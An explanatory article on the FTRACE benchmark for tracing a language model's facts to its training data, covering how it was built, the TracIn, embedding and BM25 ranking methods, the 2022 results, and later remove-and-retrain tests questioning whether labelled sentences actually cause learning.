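# FTRACE: a benchmark for tracing a language model's facts to its training data

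## How the benchmark was built in 2022

*Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTRACE, a benchmark for methods that try to find where a language model learned a fact. It contains about 1.6 million training examples made from Wikipedia sentences, some 31,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, and labels that link each question to the sentences stating its answer. A smaller companion set does the same with invented facts. A method ranks training sentences for each question and scores well when the labelled sentences are near the top. Two of the paper's seven authors worked at MIT and five at Google. The final version appeared that December at EMNLP, a computational-linguistics conference, with "Towards" added to the start of the title.

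Training-data attribution (TDA) scores training examples by how much they contributed to a given model output. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), retraining the model without the responsible examples should make the behaviour disappear. The uses of TDA listed in *Traceprop* (2026) include debugging, choosing training data, copyright and privacy analysis, and machine unlearning (making a model forget chosen data). Fact tracing is TDA applied to factual assertions. If a model completes "Paul Ehrlich used to work in" with "Frankfurt", fact tracing is the search for the training examples that taught it to do so.

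### The missing answer key

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested attribution methods on data cleaning. For example, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), Pruthi, Liu and colleagues mislabeled 10 percent of the images in a training set, trained a classifier on that set, and measured how early the mislabeled images appeared in their method's ranking. The test works because the experimenters know which labels they changed.

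Nobody had labels showing which training examples a language model's facts came from. A person cannot read through billions of examples to find the source of one assertion, and it isn't clear what that person should look for. Akyürek and colleagues write that the labels would ideally identify examples that are both necessary and sufficient for the model to give its answer. That is often impossible in an ordinary corpus, because text can imply a fact without stating it or spread it over several passages.

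The other obstacle was computation time. Influence functions, the best-known attribution technique, estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Computing them naively takes time proportional to *np*² + *p*³, for *n* training examples and *p* model parameters. Akyürek and colleagues tested a model with 580 million parameters, which is small for the field, but its *p*³ is about 2 × 10²⁶.

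### Planting facts in a model

Akyürek and colleagues got around the missing answer key in much the same way as the data-cleaning tests did, by putting the thing to be found into the model themselves. They call this novel fact injection. It runs as follows:

1. Put a large set of fill-in-the-blank questions to a pretrained model, and set aside those where the right answer is not among its top three.
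2. Fine-tune the model (train it further) on sentences that state the facts in question.
3. Put the same questions to it again, and keep those where the right answer now comes first. These are the novel facts.
4. For each novel fact, go through the fine-tuning sentences and label those that state it as its proponents.

The two thresholds are deliberately set apart, so an answer that climbs from second place to first does not count. This excludes many facts that the model already partly knew. Some answers will still change by chance, but the share of all questions with the right answer in the top three rose from 24.3 to 47.42 percent with fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues consider that rise far too large to be chance, so something in the fine-tuning data taught the model new answers.

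The procedure assumes that the model learned each novel fact from the training texts that express it. *TRAK* (2023), a later paper on a gradient-based attribution method, states this assumption explicitly. Akyürek and colleagues did not test it by removing those texts and retraining the model to see whether it lost the fact, but later researchers ran that test on FTRACE-TREx.

FTRACE defines "proponent" differently from Pruthi and colleagues. They had used the word for any training example with a positive influence score, meaning one that reduced the model's error on the prediction at hand, whatever the example was about. In FTRACE, a proponent is a sentence that states the fact, and annotators identify these sentences before anyone looks at the model. A sentence can meet either definition without meeting the other.

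### FTRACE-TREx

Labeling thousands of proponents required a corpus already annotated to show which sentence states which fact. *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) had introduced such a dataset, called TREx, which links 11 million facts to 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts (the opening passages of articles), or 6.2 million sentences. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Andorra, official language, Catalan), taken from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The annotation also records where the subject and object appear in the sentence.

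The questions come from LAMA, a test of how many facts a language model holds. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank in a sentence expressing it. The part of LAMA that FTRACE uses covers 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 facts each and a handwritten sentence template for every relation. Because these facts are a subset of TREx, a program can find a question's proponents by matching the identifiers of subject, relation and object, without anyone having to judge what a sentence means.

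The TREx sentences then have to become training examples. For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues blank out either the subject or the object, and the model learns to restore it. One of the LAMA questions is "Kenneth Leighton plays ___", with the answer "piano". TREx has a sentence about a piece that Leighton, a British composer, wrote for that instrument, and it yields these examples among others:

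| Hidden part | What the model reads | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the fact | The composer Kenneth Leighton … wrote a Fantasia … for ___ | piano |
| Subject of the fact | The composer ___ … wrote a Fantasia … for piano | Kenneth Leighton |
| Part of another fact | The ___ Kenneth Leighton … wrote a Fantasia … for piano | composer |

The top two rows are the two masked versions of the piano fact, and both count as its proponents. The version with the object hidden trains the model to predict the piano from Leighton, as the question requires, while the version with the subject hidden trains it to predict Leighton from the piano.

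The example in the bottom row exists because the sentence also gives Leighton's profession, but it leaves the words "for piano" visible, so the model may learn the piano fact from it too. FTRACE scores whole sentences, which avoids having to decide whether it does. A sentence's score is the highest score of any of its masked examples. If a method gives the three examples 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the sentence is ranked with a score of 0.7, and the method gets credit for finding it regardless of which example scored highest.

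FTRACE has 1,560,453 masked examples covering 488 relations, and 31,479 questions, called queries, covering 41 relations. These counts come from the paper's table of statistics, but its text and one of its captions give different ones. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, gives the same totals for examples and queries in its *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"*. Yu and colleagues, who reused the dataset in 2026, put the number of underlying sentences at 484,408, or a little over three masked examples per sentence. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) counts 34,039 facts in the TREx part of LAMA, so FTRACE has about 92 percent as many queries.

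Akyürek and colleagues describe the labels as semi-automatic and list this as a limitation. Software linked facts to text in TREx by distant supervision, which assumes that a text expresses a Wikidata relation between two things if it mentions both. Petroni and colleagues warn that the result can be noisy, though they also cite an accuracy of 97.8 percent reported by TREx's makers.

That figure may overstate the quality of the labels as FTRACE uses them. According to the project page of *T-REx*, the crowdworkers who checked the links judged whether the *document* explicitly mentioned a fact, but FTRACE needs the *sentence* to state it. The sample entry on the same page links the fact that Andorra's official language is Catalan to the opening sentence of the Andorra abstract, where "Catalan" only introduces the country's name in that language. The abstract names the official language several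 sentences later, so a crowdworker judging the whole document would rightly have approved the fact.

FTRACE's own sample record has a similar flaw. Its sentence explains that the name "Austroasiatic" comes from the Latin words for "south" and "Asia", and the masking hides "South Asia". The labels, decoded from their Wikidata numbers, make the sentence a proponent of two facts, that South Asia is part of Asia and that its continent is Asia, but the sentence states neither. Even the Leighton sentence says only that he wrote for the piano, not that he played it. A handful of samples can't give an error rate, but these show that a sentence labeled as stating a fact often only mentions the fact's subject and object.

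### FTRACE-Synth

Real facts add two more complications. A fact may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, before any fine-tuning. A proponent also usually shares rare words with its query, such as the name Kenneth Leighton here, so a plain word search can find it without any information about the model.

Akyürek and colleagues argue that keyword matching alone cannot solve FTRACE-TREx, because sentences phrase relations in varied ways and because subjects and objects have an average of 1.32 written forms each. The second reason is weaker than it sounds. Every subject or object has at least one form, so an average of 1.32 means that at least two thirds have exactly one, and these are spelled the same way in the query and the sentence.

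FTRACE-Synth, the synthetic half of the benchmark, deals with both complications by using invented facts. It has 5,000 entities, each named by a number. Each name has four written forms, since the number can be in Arabic or Roman numerals and can come before or after the word "entity". Entity 2686, for example, appears as entity-2686, 2686-entity, entity-MMDCLXXXVI or MMDCLXXXVI-entity. The 37 relations, which range from place of birth to twin cities, each have two phrasings. For example, "X was awarded the Y" is paraphrased as "Y given to X".

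Each training example joins two facts with a comma and masks an entity in each, so even a perfect proponent contains an unrelated fact as well as the relevant one. Sentences in the real data also tend to express several facts.

For example, the answer to the query "___ given to entity-2686" is entity number 4653. A proponent could read "MMDCLXXXVI-entity was awarded the ___", with "4653-entity" to fill in. It expresses the same fact but shares no words with the query. The paper's word search splits text at spaces, so it treats even "entity-2686" and "2686-entity" as unrelated words.

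The synthetic set rules out prior knowledge, because no web page in the pretraining data reports an award to entity 2686. Its labels are exact because a program wrote every sentence from a known list of facts. Word overlap is still a clue, but not a dependable one. Some proponents repeat their query's wording, as in one sample in the paper that uses the same written form of the entity and the same phrasing of the relation. A word search will find those proponents but miss the ones that use another form. The tradeoff is less realism, since nobody trains a language model on strings like these.

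### Scoring a method

Akyürek and colleagues used mT5-base, a multilingual model from Google, throughout, and fine-tuned it on the TREx examples for 60,000 steps. They tested three ranking methods: TracIn, the gradient-based method of Pruthi and colleagues; similarity between the model's internal representations of two texts; and BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words without using the model.

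Two measures from information retrieval turn a ranking into a number. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks only at the best-placed proponent of each query:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

Here *Q* is the set of queries and rank*_q* is the position of the first true proponent for query *q*. If the first true proponents for three queries are at positions 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, about 0.53. A query adds 1 to the sum if a true proponent is ranked first, 0.5 if the first one is ranked second, and less than 0.1 if none is in the top ten.

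Recall@10 asks how many of the proponents a method finds near the top. With *P*(*q*) for the proponents of query *q*, and Top₁₀(*q*) for the ten highest-ranked results:

$$\text{Recall@10} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{|\text{Top}_{10}(q)\cap P(q)|}{|P(q)|}$$

A common fact can have dozens of proponents, but recall@10 counts only those in the top ten results, so a query with forty proponents can score at most 0.25. Later papers do not all define recall@10 this way. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) count the share of facts with at least one proponent in the top ten, which gives higher numbers for the same ranking.

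Ideally each method would rank the entire training set. Gradient methods were too slow for that. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on data-centre graphics processors to score a few hundred examples for one query, and at that rate a single query against all 1.56 million would have taken weeks. There were known shortcuts that compress the gradients, but the authors avoided them, because a poor result could then have been the fault of the compression. They had each method rank a small candidate set instead, made up of:

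- all true proponents of the query
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 random examples of any kind

The examples with the same answer were included because attribution methods tended to retrieve such examples whether or not they were relevant. For the Leighton query, these would be other sentences with "piano" as the hidden word. The tests used three random samples of 200 queries each, rather than all 31,479.

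Leaving out most of the training set makes the task easier. The first proponent's rank is one plus the number of wrong examples that score above it. The candidate set keeps every proponent and drops most of the wrong examples, so this rank can only improve or stay the same. Each method's MRR on the candidate set is therefore an upper bound on its MRR over the full training set.

For BM25 the bound is exact. Any wrong example that beats the first proponent on BM25's own score is among BM25's top 100, and those are all in the set. (The argument fails when the first proponent lies below the top 100, but such a query adds next to nothing to the average in either case.) So if some method *m* has a lower MRR than BM25 on the candidates, then

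$$\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(m) \le \text{MRR}_{\text{cand}}(m) < \text{MRR}_{\text{cand}}(\text{BM25}) = \text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(\text{BM25})$$

and the loss carries over to the full training set. A win need not. The set contains all the sentences most likely to mislead BM25, while those most likely to mislead a gradient method are in it only by luck or because they share the answer. A method could beat BM25 among a few hundred candidates and still, over the full data, place thousands of irrelevant sentences above the first proponent. Chang and colleagues later found that small candidate sets had indeed flattered some methods.

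### Other limits the authors acknowledged

The pretraining data of mT5 includes all of Wikipedia, and therefore the facts in TREx. A novel fact in FTRACE-TREx is thus one that the model could not produce before fine-tuning, even though its pretraining data contained it. Fine-tuning may have partly taught the model the task format. In pretraining, mT5 had learned to fill several blanks per passage, and when given a single blank it tended to write too much, so Akyürek and colleagues cut off everything after its first answer. The model may already have stored some facts and needed only practice with the format to produce them. In that case, almost any fine-tuning sentence could have helped, whether or not it was a proponent.

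A model can also learn a fact indirectly. From a sentence that places something in Honolulu, it may infer that the thing is in Hawaii, though no sentence says so. The labels do not cover such inferences, so a method that correctly traced the answer to the Honolulu sentence would lose points. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains much of the methods' error. Most of the mistakes they read were not of this kind. Typically, the passage had the right relation but the wrong subject and object. They judged from reading that such passages had no value for inferring the fact, but did not check this with a training run.

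All the tests used only mT5-base, an encoder-decoder model, which reads a whole passage and then writes the missing piece. Most chatbots instead run on models that continue a text from left to right. According to the dataset card, users can convert the examples into left-to-right completions, so the data also works with those models.

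## What the 2022 tests found

On real facts, BM25 ranked the labelled sentences higher than either of the methods that look inside the model. On invented facts, both of those methods ranked them higher than BM25 did. Both model-based methods also depend partly on shared words, so interpreting these results requires knowing what each method computes.

### From influence functions to TracIn

Gradient-based methods start from the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient shows, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly.

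Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a tool from robust statistics and applied it to neural networks. Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ with the lowest total loss, and a training example *z* then receives a little extra weight ε. Near its minimum the loss is shaped like a bowl, and the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The extra weight moves the minimum by −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). Multiplying this shift by the gradient for a query *q*, and dividing by ε, gives the effect on the query's loss:

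$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = -\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A negative value means that *z* lowers the loss and so helps the model answer *q*. Removing *z* amounts to setting ε to −1/*n*, so the formula also estimates the effect of deleting *z* and retraining. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. But the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, and neither assumption holds for a language model.

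The Hessian, which has *p*² entries, also makes influence functions slow to compute. Koh and Liang had ways to avoid writing it out, but Akyürek and colleagues judged that even these took too much computation for fact tracing, so they used TracIn instead.

TracIn doesn't need the Hessian, because it follows training as it happens instead of asking where training would have ended up. In plain gradient descent, a step on example *z* with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*, θ*ₜ*). For a small step, the change in the query's loss is roughly the query's gradient times the change in the parameters:

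$$L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

If the two gradients point the same way, learning *z* also improves the answer to *q*. *z*'s TracIn score is the sum of this effect over every step that used *z*. Pruthi and colleagues compared the approximation with the actual change in loss on a small digit classifier and found a correlation of 0.978.

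In practice, the sum covers only a few saved checkpoints, because the parameters are not usually stored after every step. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this may make the estimates less accurate. The derivation also assumes one training example per step, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow.

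Akyürek and colleagues made two changes. The first was to divide by the lengths of the gradients, which turns the product into a cosine:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t}\frac{\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\rVert}$$

Without normalization, an unusual training example with a huge gradient can rank first for almost any query. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 0). A training gradient of (0.9, 0.1) points in almost the same direction and has a dot product of 0.9 with the query, while a gradient of (10, 30), which points mostly elsewhere, has a dot product of 10. Their cosine similarities are 0.99 and 0.32, so the better-aligned gradient ranks higher. However, cosine similarity measures only how well the two gradients align and no longer estimates how much the loss fell.

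For the second change, Akyürek and colleagues rescaled the gradients the way mT5's optimizer, Adafactor, does before comparing them. Adafactor rescales each parameter's gradient using a running record of its past size, so raw gradients don't describe the steps that training took.

### Embedding similarity and BM25

The embedding method involves no loss and no training history. As the model reads a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every word or word fragment. The method averages a layer's vectors into a single vector *e* and compares two texts by the cosine between them:

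$$\text{Embed}(z,q) = \frac{e(z)\cdot e(q)}{\lVert e(z)\rVert\,\lVert e(q)\rVert}$$

This method finds texts that the model represents similarly. Akyürek and colleagues concede that it has less theoretical justification than the gradient methods, but earlier work found that it sometimes outperformed them.

BM25 treats a text as a bag of words. The version in FTRACE adds up a score for each word *w* in the query:

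$$\text{BM25}(z,q) = \sum_{w\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_w}\left(\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,w)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(z,w)}+1\right)$$

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. *N* is the number of training examples and *N_w* the number that contain *w*. With 1.56 million examples, a word found in ten of them has a weight of about 12, while a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The fraction rises with *f*(*z*, *w*), the number of times *w* occurs in the training example, but with diminishing returns, and it always stays below *k*₁ + 1. *L*(*z*) is the example's length and *L*_avg the average length, so a match in a long text counts for less. The constants *k*₁ and *b* set the strength of the diminishing returns and the length adjustment.

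The final "+1" comes from BM25+, a variant that Lv and Zhai introduced in *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization* (2011). They had noticed that a very long document containing a query word could score hardly better than a document without it, so they added a fixed bonus for any match. But the formula here adds the bonus for every query word, whether or not the word occurs in the example, so every example's score rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change.

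The choice of BM25 variant probably matters little. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, compared eight variants on three news collections and found no significant differences in effectiveness. Akyürek and colleagues used *rank_bm25*, a free Python library from PyPI, with its default settings.

The paper's appendix lists each method's top three results for the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___". All three BM25 results were masked versions of the sentence about Leighton's piano piece, so the first result was correct and the reciprocal rank was 1. In one of the three, Leighton's name is hidden in the input, which suggests that the search also matched words in the hidden answers. The embedding method's first two results were about other people called Leighton, an artist and a silent-film actress. The composer came third, for a reciprocal rank of 1/3.

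TracIn's top three sentences were about a man educated at Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray, and a church on Leighton Road in Ipswich. None is a proponent, so TracIn's reciprocal rank for this query is at most 1/4. Each sentence shares a name with the query, so TracIn was also responding to words, though it was worse than BM25 at ranking the sentence with both names first.

### Results on real facts

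The main test on FTRACE-TREx used only novel facts, in three random samples of 200 queries. Akyürek and colleagues ran the model-based methods on both the fine-tuned and the pretrained model. For TracIn, they used three checkpoints from each stage of training. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100. BM25 and the answer-matching baseline don't use the model, so each has the same score in both columns.

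| Method | MRR, fine-tuned | MRR, pretrained | Recall@10, fine-tuned | Recall@10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 77.55 | 60.89 | 60.89 |
| TracIn | 48.56 | 62.38 | 56.02 | 57.54 |
| Embeddings | 64.29 | 60.59 | 57.89 | 54.91 |
| TracIn + embeddings | 58.52 | 67.66 | 61.72 | 61.59 |
| Same answer only | 14.50 | 14.50 | 10.32 | 10.32 |

The bottom row is a baseline that gives the same score to every sentence with the right answer. It is included to check that the other methods do more than find those sentences, and it did far worse than they did.

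BM25's MRR was about ten points higher than that of the best alternative, the sum of the TracIn and embedding scores on the pretrained model. The variation between samples was much smaller, at 1.50 points for BM25 and 0.22 for the combination. The comparison also favored the model-based methods, because Akyürek and colleagues tuned them and reported the best choice of layers for each, while BM25 ran untuned. In addition, the scores for the model-based methods, unlike BM25's, are only upper bounds.

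The scores for recall@10 are closer. According to the paper's text, BM25 beat the neural methods on both measures. It did beat TracIn and embeddings separately, but the paper's table lists two scores for their combination, 61.72 and 61.59, that are slightly above BM25's 60.89. The result on this measure is best read as a tie, because the combination's lead is less than one point, BM25's recall varied by 2.31 points between samples, and the combination's scores are again upper bounds.

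These scores measure agreement with the labels, not whether the labelled sentences caused the model to learn the facts. *TRAK* examined that question the next year. Chang and colleagues later found that the text stating a fact is often not the text that most influences the model's answer.

### Which settings mattered

Akyürek and colleagues also changed TracIn's settings one at a time. Dropping the normalization lowered MRR by 32.90 points with pretraining checkpoints, more than half the score, and by 3.36 points with fine-tuning checkpoints. Dropping the Adafactor rescaling lowered it by 7.20 points with pretraining checkpoints and 3.83 with fine-tuning ones. Both fine-tuning drops were smaller than the variation between samples. Using the best single checkpoint instead of all three made almost no difference.

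Including the end-of-text marker in the target answer affected TracIn's results more than the rescaling did. With pretraining checkpoints, the marker lowered MRR by 24.77 points. The model had learned in pretraining to fill several blanks in a row, so it assigned a low probability to stopping after one answer. With fine-tuning checkpoints, the marker raised MRR by 5.50 points to about 54, which is higher than the 48.56 in the main results but still far below BM25.

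The paper also reports changes in recall@10 for these variants, but they appear to be miscalculated. In seven of the eight cases, adding the reported change to TracIn's original recall gives exactly the variant's MRR. For example, removing the normalization lowers the pretraining MRR from 62.38 to 29.48, and subtracting the reported recall loss of 28.06 from the original recall of 57.54 also gives 29.48. Apparently someone subtracted the original recall from the variant's MRR, so only the MRR changes are usable.

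Both model-based methods worked best with the embedding layer, the first layer, where the model looks up a vector for each word. These vectors don't yet depend on context, and averaging them gives something close to a word search with some tolerance for similar words. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the embedding method's success comes from lexical similarity, which is what BM25 measures.

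TracIn is a more complicated case. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, showed that on the embedding layer its score is a sum over shared words. A word's vector has a nonzero gradient only if the word occurs in the text, so for a single checkpoint, without normalization, the score is

$$\sum_{w\,\in\,z\,\cap\,q}\frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial\theta_w}\cdot\frac{\partial L(q)}{\partial\theta_w}$$

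where θ*_w* is the vector for word *w*. Words that appear in only one of the two texts contribute nothing.

Each gradient depends on context because it has passed back through the whole model, so this is still more than plain word matching. Yeh and colleagues compared sentences containing "not". The gradients for that word had a similarity of 0.34 when both sentences used it as an ordinary negation, and −0.05 when one used it in "not only". Two texts that share no ordinary words can also get a nonzero score through markers that appear in every input. In FTRACE, the marker for the blank could have this effect.

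Yeh and colleagues tested their version on text classifiers by deleting the top-ranked training examples and retraining. On news articles, the model's score for the correct class fell by an average of 0.17 when the examples were chosen using embedding-layer gradients, 0.09 using a measure based on word frequencies, and 0.02 using last-layer gradients. Embedding-layer gradients were thus better than word frequencies at finding text that affects a classifier. The researchers attribute the last layer's weak result to its gradients being similar for most examples, which therefore get large scores of opposite sign that nearly cancel out.

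### Saturation and the choice of checkpoint

Akyürek and colleagues suggest that saturation hurt TracIn's performance. If the model gives the right answer a probability of *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and its gradient with respect to the answer's raw score has size 1 − *p*. That size is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.001 when *p* is 0.999, so once the model knows a fact well, hardly any gradient is left to compare with the training examples. Normalization restores the gradient's length but can't recover its direction if mostly noise remains. Later work tried to fix the problem of saturation by using the log-odds of the answer in place of the loss.

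They also suspected that when pretraining includes many similar sentences, each may contribute only a little to the model's knowledge of a fact, so each candidate has only a weak signal.

The main test used only novel facts because of saturation. On these facts, TracIn scored 62.38 with pretraining checkpoints and 48.56 with fine-tuning checkpoints. Akyürek and colleagues call this surprising. The model learned to answer during fine-tuning, so checkpoints from that stage should work best.

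This result is stranger still because the pretraining checkpoints came from steps 5,100, 10,200 and 15,300 of 80,000, long before fine-tuning. Pruthi and colleagues note that TracIn can legitimately score a text the model has not trained on, as an estimate of the effect that training on it would have had at that checkpoint. But these checkpoints contain no record of what the model later learned from the fine-tuning sentences. TracIn's best result on the novel facts therefore came from similarities between the texts in an early model's representations. Shared words are a likely source of much of that similarity, since the embedding layer did best.

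If saturation had kept increasing after the first fine-tuning checkpoint, at step 5,000 of 60,000, later checkpoints should have scored worse. The MRR instead stayed roughly level, with values of 49.07 at step 5,000, 47.30 at step 10,000 and 48.69 at step 30,000. Saturation could still explain the low fine-tuning score if the model had mastered the novel facts before step 5,000.

The results of a further test in the appendix fit the saturation explanation even less well. The test uses facts the model learned during pretraining, which should be the most saturated by the time of fine-tuning.

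| When the model learned the facts | TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During pretraining | 54.45 | 64.18 | 77.62 |
| During fine-tuning | 62.38 | 48.56 | 77.55 |

In each row, TracIn did better with checkpoints from the stage in which the model did *not* learn the facts. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of facts, because those learned in pretraining have about 2.5 times as many proponents. That is a fair objection to comparing the rows, but within a row the queries and their proponents are the same, and saturation predicts that pretraining checkpoints will do better in the top row. Word similarity doesn't explain the crossover either, and the paper offers no tested explanation.

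### Results on invented facts

The pretrained model answered none of the questions in FTRACE-Synth, but it answered 81 percent after fine-tuning on the synthetic sentences. Akyürek and colleagues ran the ranking test on two samples of 200 queries. Precision@10 is the share of the top ten results that are proponents.

| Method | MRR | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 100.00 | 99.50 | 8.02 |
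| Embeddings | 99.58 | 97.12 | 7.83 |
| TracIn + embeddings | 100.00 | 98.07 | 7.91 |
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02 | 4.20 |
| Same answer only | 36.47 | 30.43 | 2.45 |

Recall is low for every method because each query has so many proponents. If ten correct results are about 8 percent of a query's proponents, the query must have around 124.

TracIn ranked a true proponent first for every query, and almost everything else in its top ten was also correct. About half of BM25's top ten was wrong. This shows that the model-based methods can find sentences that word matching misses, such as sentences that use another form of an entity's name.

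The 100.00 doesn't show that TracIn would beat BM25 over the whole synthetic training set, because it is an upper bound from a candidate set with at most 300 wrong examples. With 124 proponents in the set, a random ranking would put one of them first more than a quarter of the time. The full set has about 3.2 million masked examples. If TracIn ranked one wrong example in 10,000 above the first proponent, around 300 wrong examples would come before it in the full set. The same error rate would seldom show up among 300 wrong candidates.

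Akyürek and colleagues interpret the reversal as support for their account, because the gradient method performs better once saturation and the other complications are removed. But the synthetic set also reduces word overlap, has exact labels, and replaces varied prose with a few fixed sentence patterns, and any of these differences could have affected the scores.

BM25's MRR was about ten points higher on the synthetic set than on real facts, despite the reduced overlap, because one proponent that repeats the query's wording is enough for a high MRR. The order changed because the model-based methods improved much more. TracIn rose by 51 points with fine-tuning checkpoints, and the embedding method rose by 35. The embedding method uses no gradients, so a loss of gradient signal can't explain its lower score on real facts. Cleaner labels, simpler sentences or an easier candidate set may have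 raised its score on the synthetic set, and the same cause may have raised TracIn's. Separating the effects of saturation and word overlap would take a test that changes only one of them, such as a test on invented facts with a single spelling for every name.

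## Whether the labelled sentences cause the learning: tests of 2023 and 2024

FTRACE's scores rest on the assumption that the model learned each fact from the sentences labelled as stating it. In 2023, Sung Min Park and colleagues at MIT retrained the model without those sentences, and it still answered most of the questions. In 2024, Chang and colleagues found, using a much larger model, that sentences stating a fact often affect the answer less than other text does.

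Both results distinguish supporting text, which states or implies a fact, from influential text, which changes the model's answer and need not state the fact. FTRACE treats the two as the same, but its labels mark supporting text, which may not have affected the model.

### How TRAK works

Park and colleagues ran their test to explain a poor score for their own attribution method, *TRAK* (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel). TRAK replaces the neural network with a simpler model, for which statisticians have a good formula for the effect of deleting one training example. The steps are:

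1. Take the log-odds of the correct answer, *f* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and approximate it as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. Training then becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical model, with each example's gradient ∇*f* as its input.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens it from hundreds of millions of numbers to a much smaller vector φ. Random projection roughly preserves dot products, and the formula needs nothing else.
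3. Score each training example *z* for the query *q* with the formula below.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, because two training runs can produce different models. Then set very small scores to zero.

For a single model, the score is

$$\text{TRAK}(z,q) = \phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$$

where Φ stacks the projected gradients of all training examples and *p_z* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for *z*. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions in which many examples have large gradients. Suppose the squared gradients add up to 10,000 in one direction and 100 in another. The same amount of agreement between *z* and *q* then counts 100 times as much in the second direction.

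This matrix is the main difference between TRAK and TracIn. On a two-class image task, Park and colleagues compared TRAK's predictions with the behaviour of models retrained on random halves of the data. The correlation was 0.499 with the matrix and 0.056 without it.

The factor 1 − *p_z* gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts well. It also appears in the gradient of the ordinary loss, where it causes saturation. TRAK keeps the factor for the training example but drops it for the query, so a query that the model answers with near certainty still has a usable gradient.

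On FTRACE-TREx, TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. Park and colleagues used mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those of 2022. Still, Akyürek and colleagues' tuned version of TracIn had scored between 0.49 and 0.62 on the larger mT5-base, so TRAK's lead over TracIn may be partly due to a weak baseline.

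### Deleting the sentences and retraining

For the remove-and-retrain test, Park and colleagues chose 50 novel facts whose questions the pretrained model answered incorrectly and the model fine-tuned on all the data answered correctly. They then made three reduced training sets, fine-tuned the pretrained model on each, and averaged the results over eight models.

| What they deleted | Training examples deleted | Fall in accuracy |
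|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| Every labelled proponent | 10,780 | 12% |

Accuracy stayed at about 88 percent without the labelled sentences. It should have dropped to near zero if those sentences had taught the model these facts. The number of deleted examples doesn't explain TRAK's larger effect, since BM25's set was slightly bigger.

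With 50 questions, the difference between 10 and 12 percent is one question. The experiment also had no control that deleted random examples. Some answers may change whenever a model is retrained, so part of each fall could be noise, and the effect of the labelled sentences could be even smaller than the falls suggest.

The test also deleted the examples for all 50 facts at once. A training example that helps with many questions, perhaps by teaching the model how to answer a certain type of question, could therefore produce a large fall without being the source of any particular fact. (Researchers repeated the retraining test in 2026.)

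### Why the model still knew the facts

Park and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The labels may contain errors, though they doubt that errors alone could produce such a large gap. The model may combine facts. It can work out which country has the largest pyramid from "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", but neither sentence is a proponent. Or the model may learn from sentence patterns. A sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

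Missing labels are a more serious problem than wrong ones here, because an unlabelled statement of a fact would have stayed in the training data. When Chang and colleagues made their own sentence labels from TREx, they found that its annotations left many mentions of subjects and objects unmarked, so relying on them alone missed many sentences that state a fact. But BM25 doesn't use the labels, and its top 500 should include many of the missed sentences, since they usually share names with the query. Deleting that set barely hurt the model either, which suggests that missing labels are not the main explanation.

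mT5 may also have learned the facts in pretraining, since it had already seen Wikipedia. Deleting sentences from the fine-tuning data would not remove that knowledge. This would explain why removing the proponents had so little effect, and TRAK may have done better by finding the examples from which the model learned the question format. Nobody checked this explanation in 2023, and it is hard to rule out in a test that uses real facts and a model pretrained on Wikipedia.

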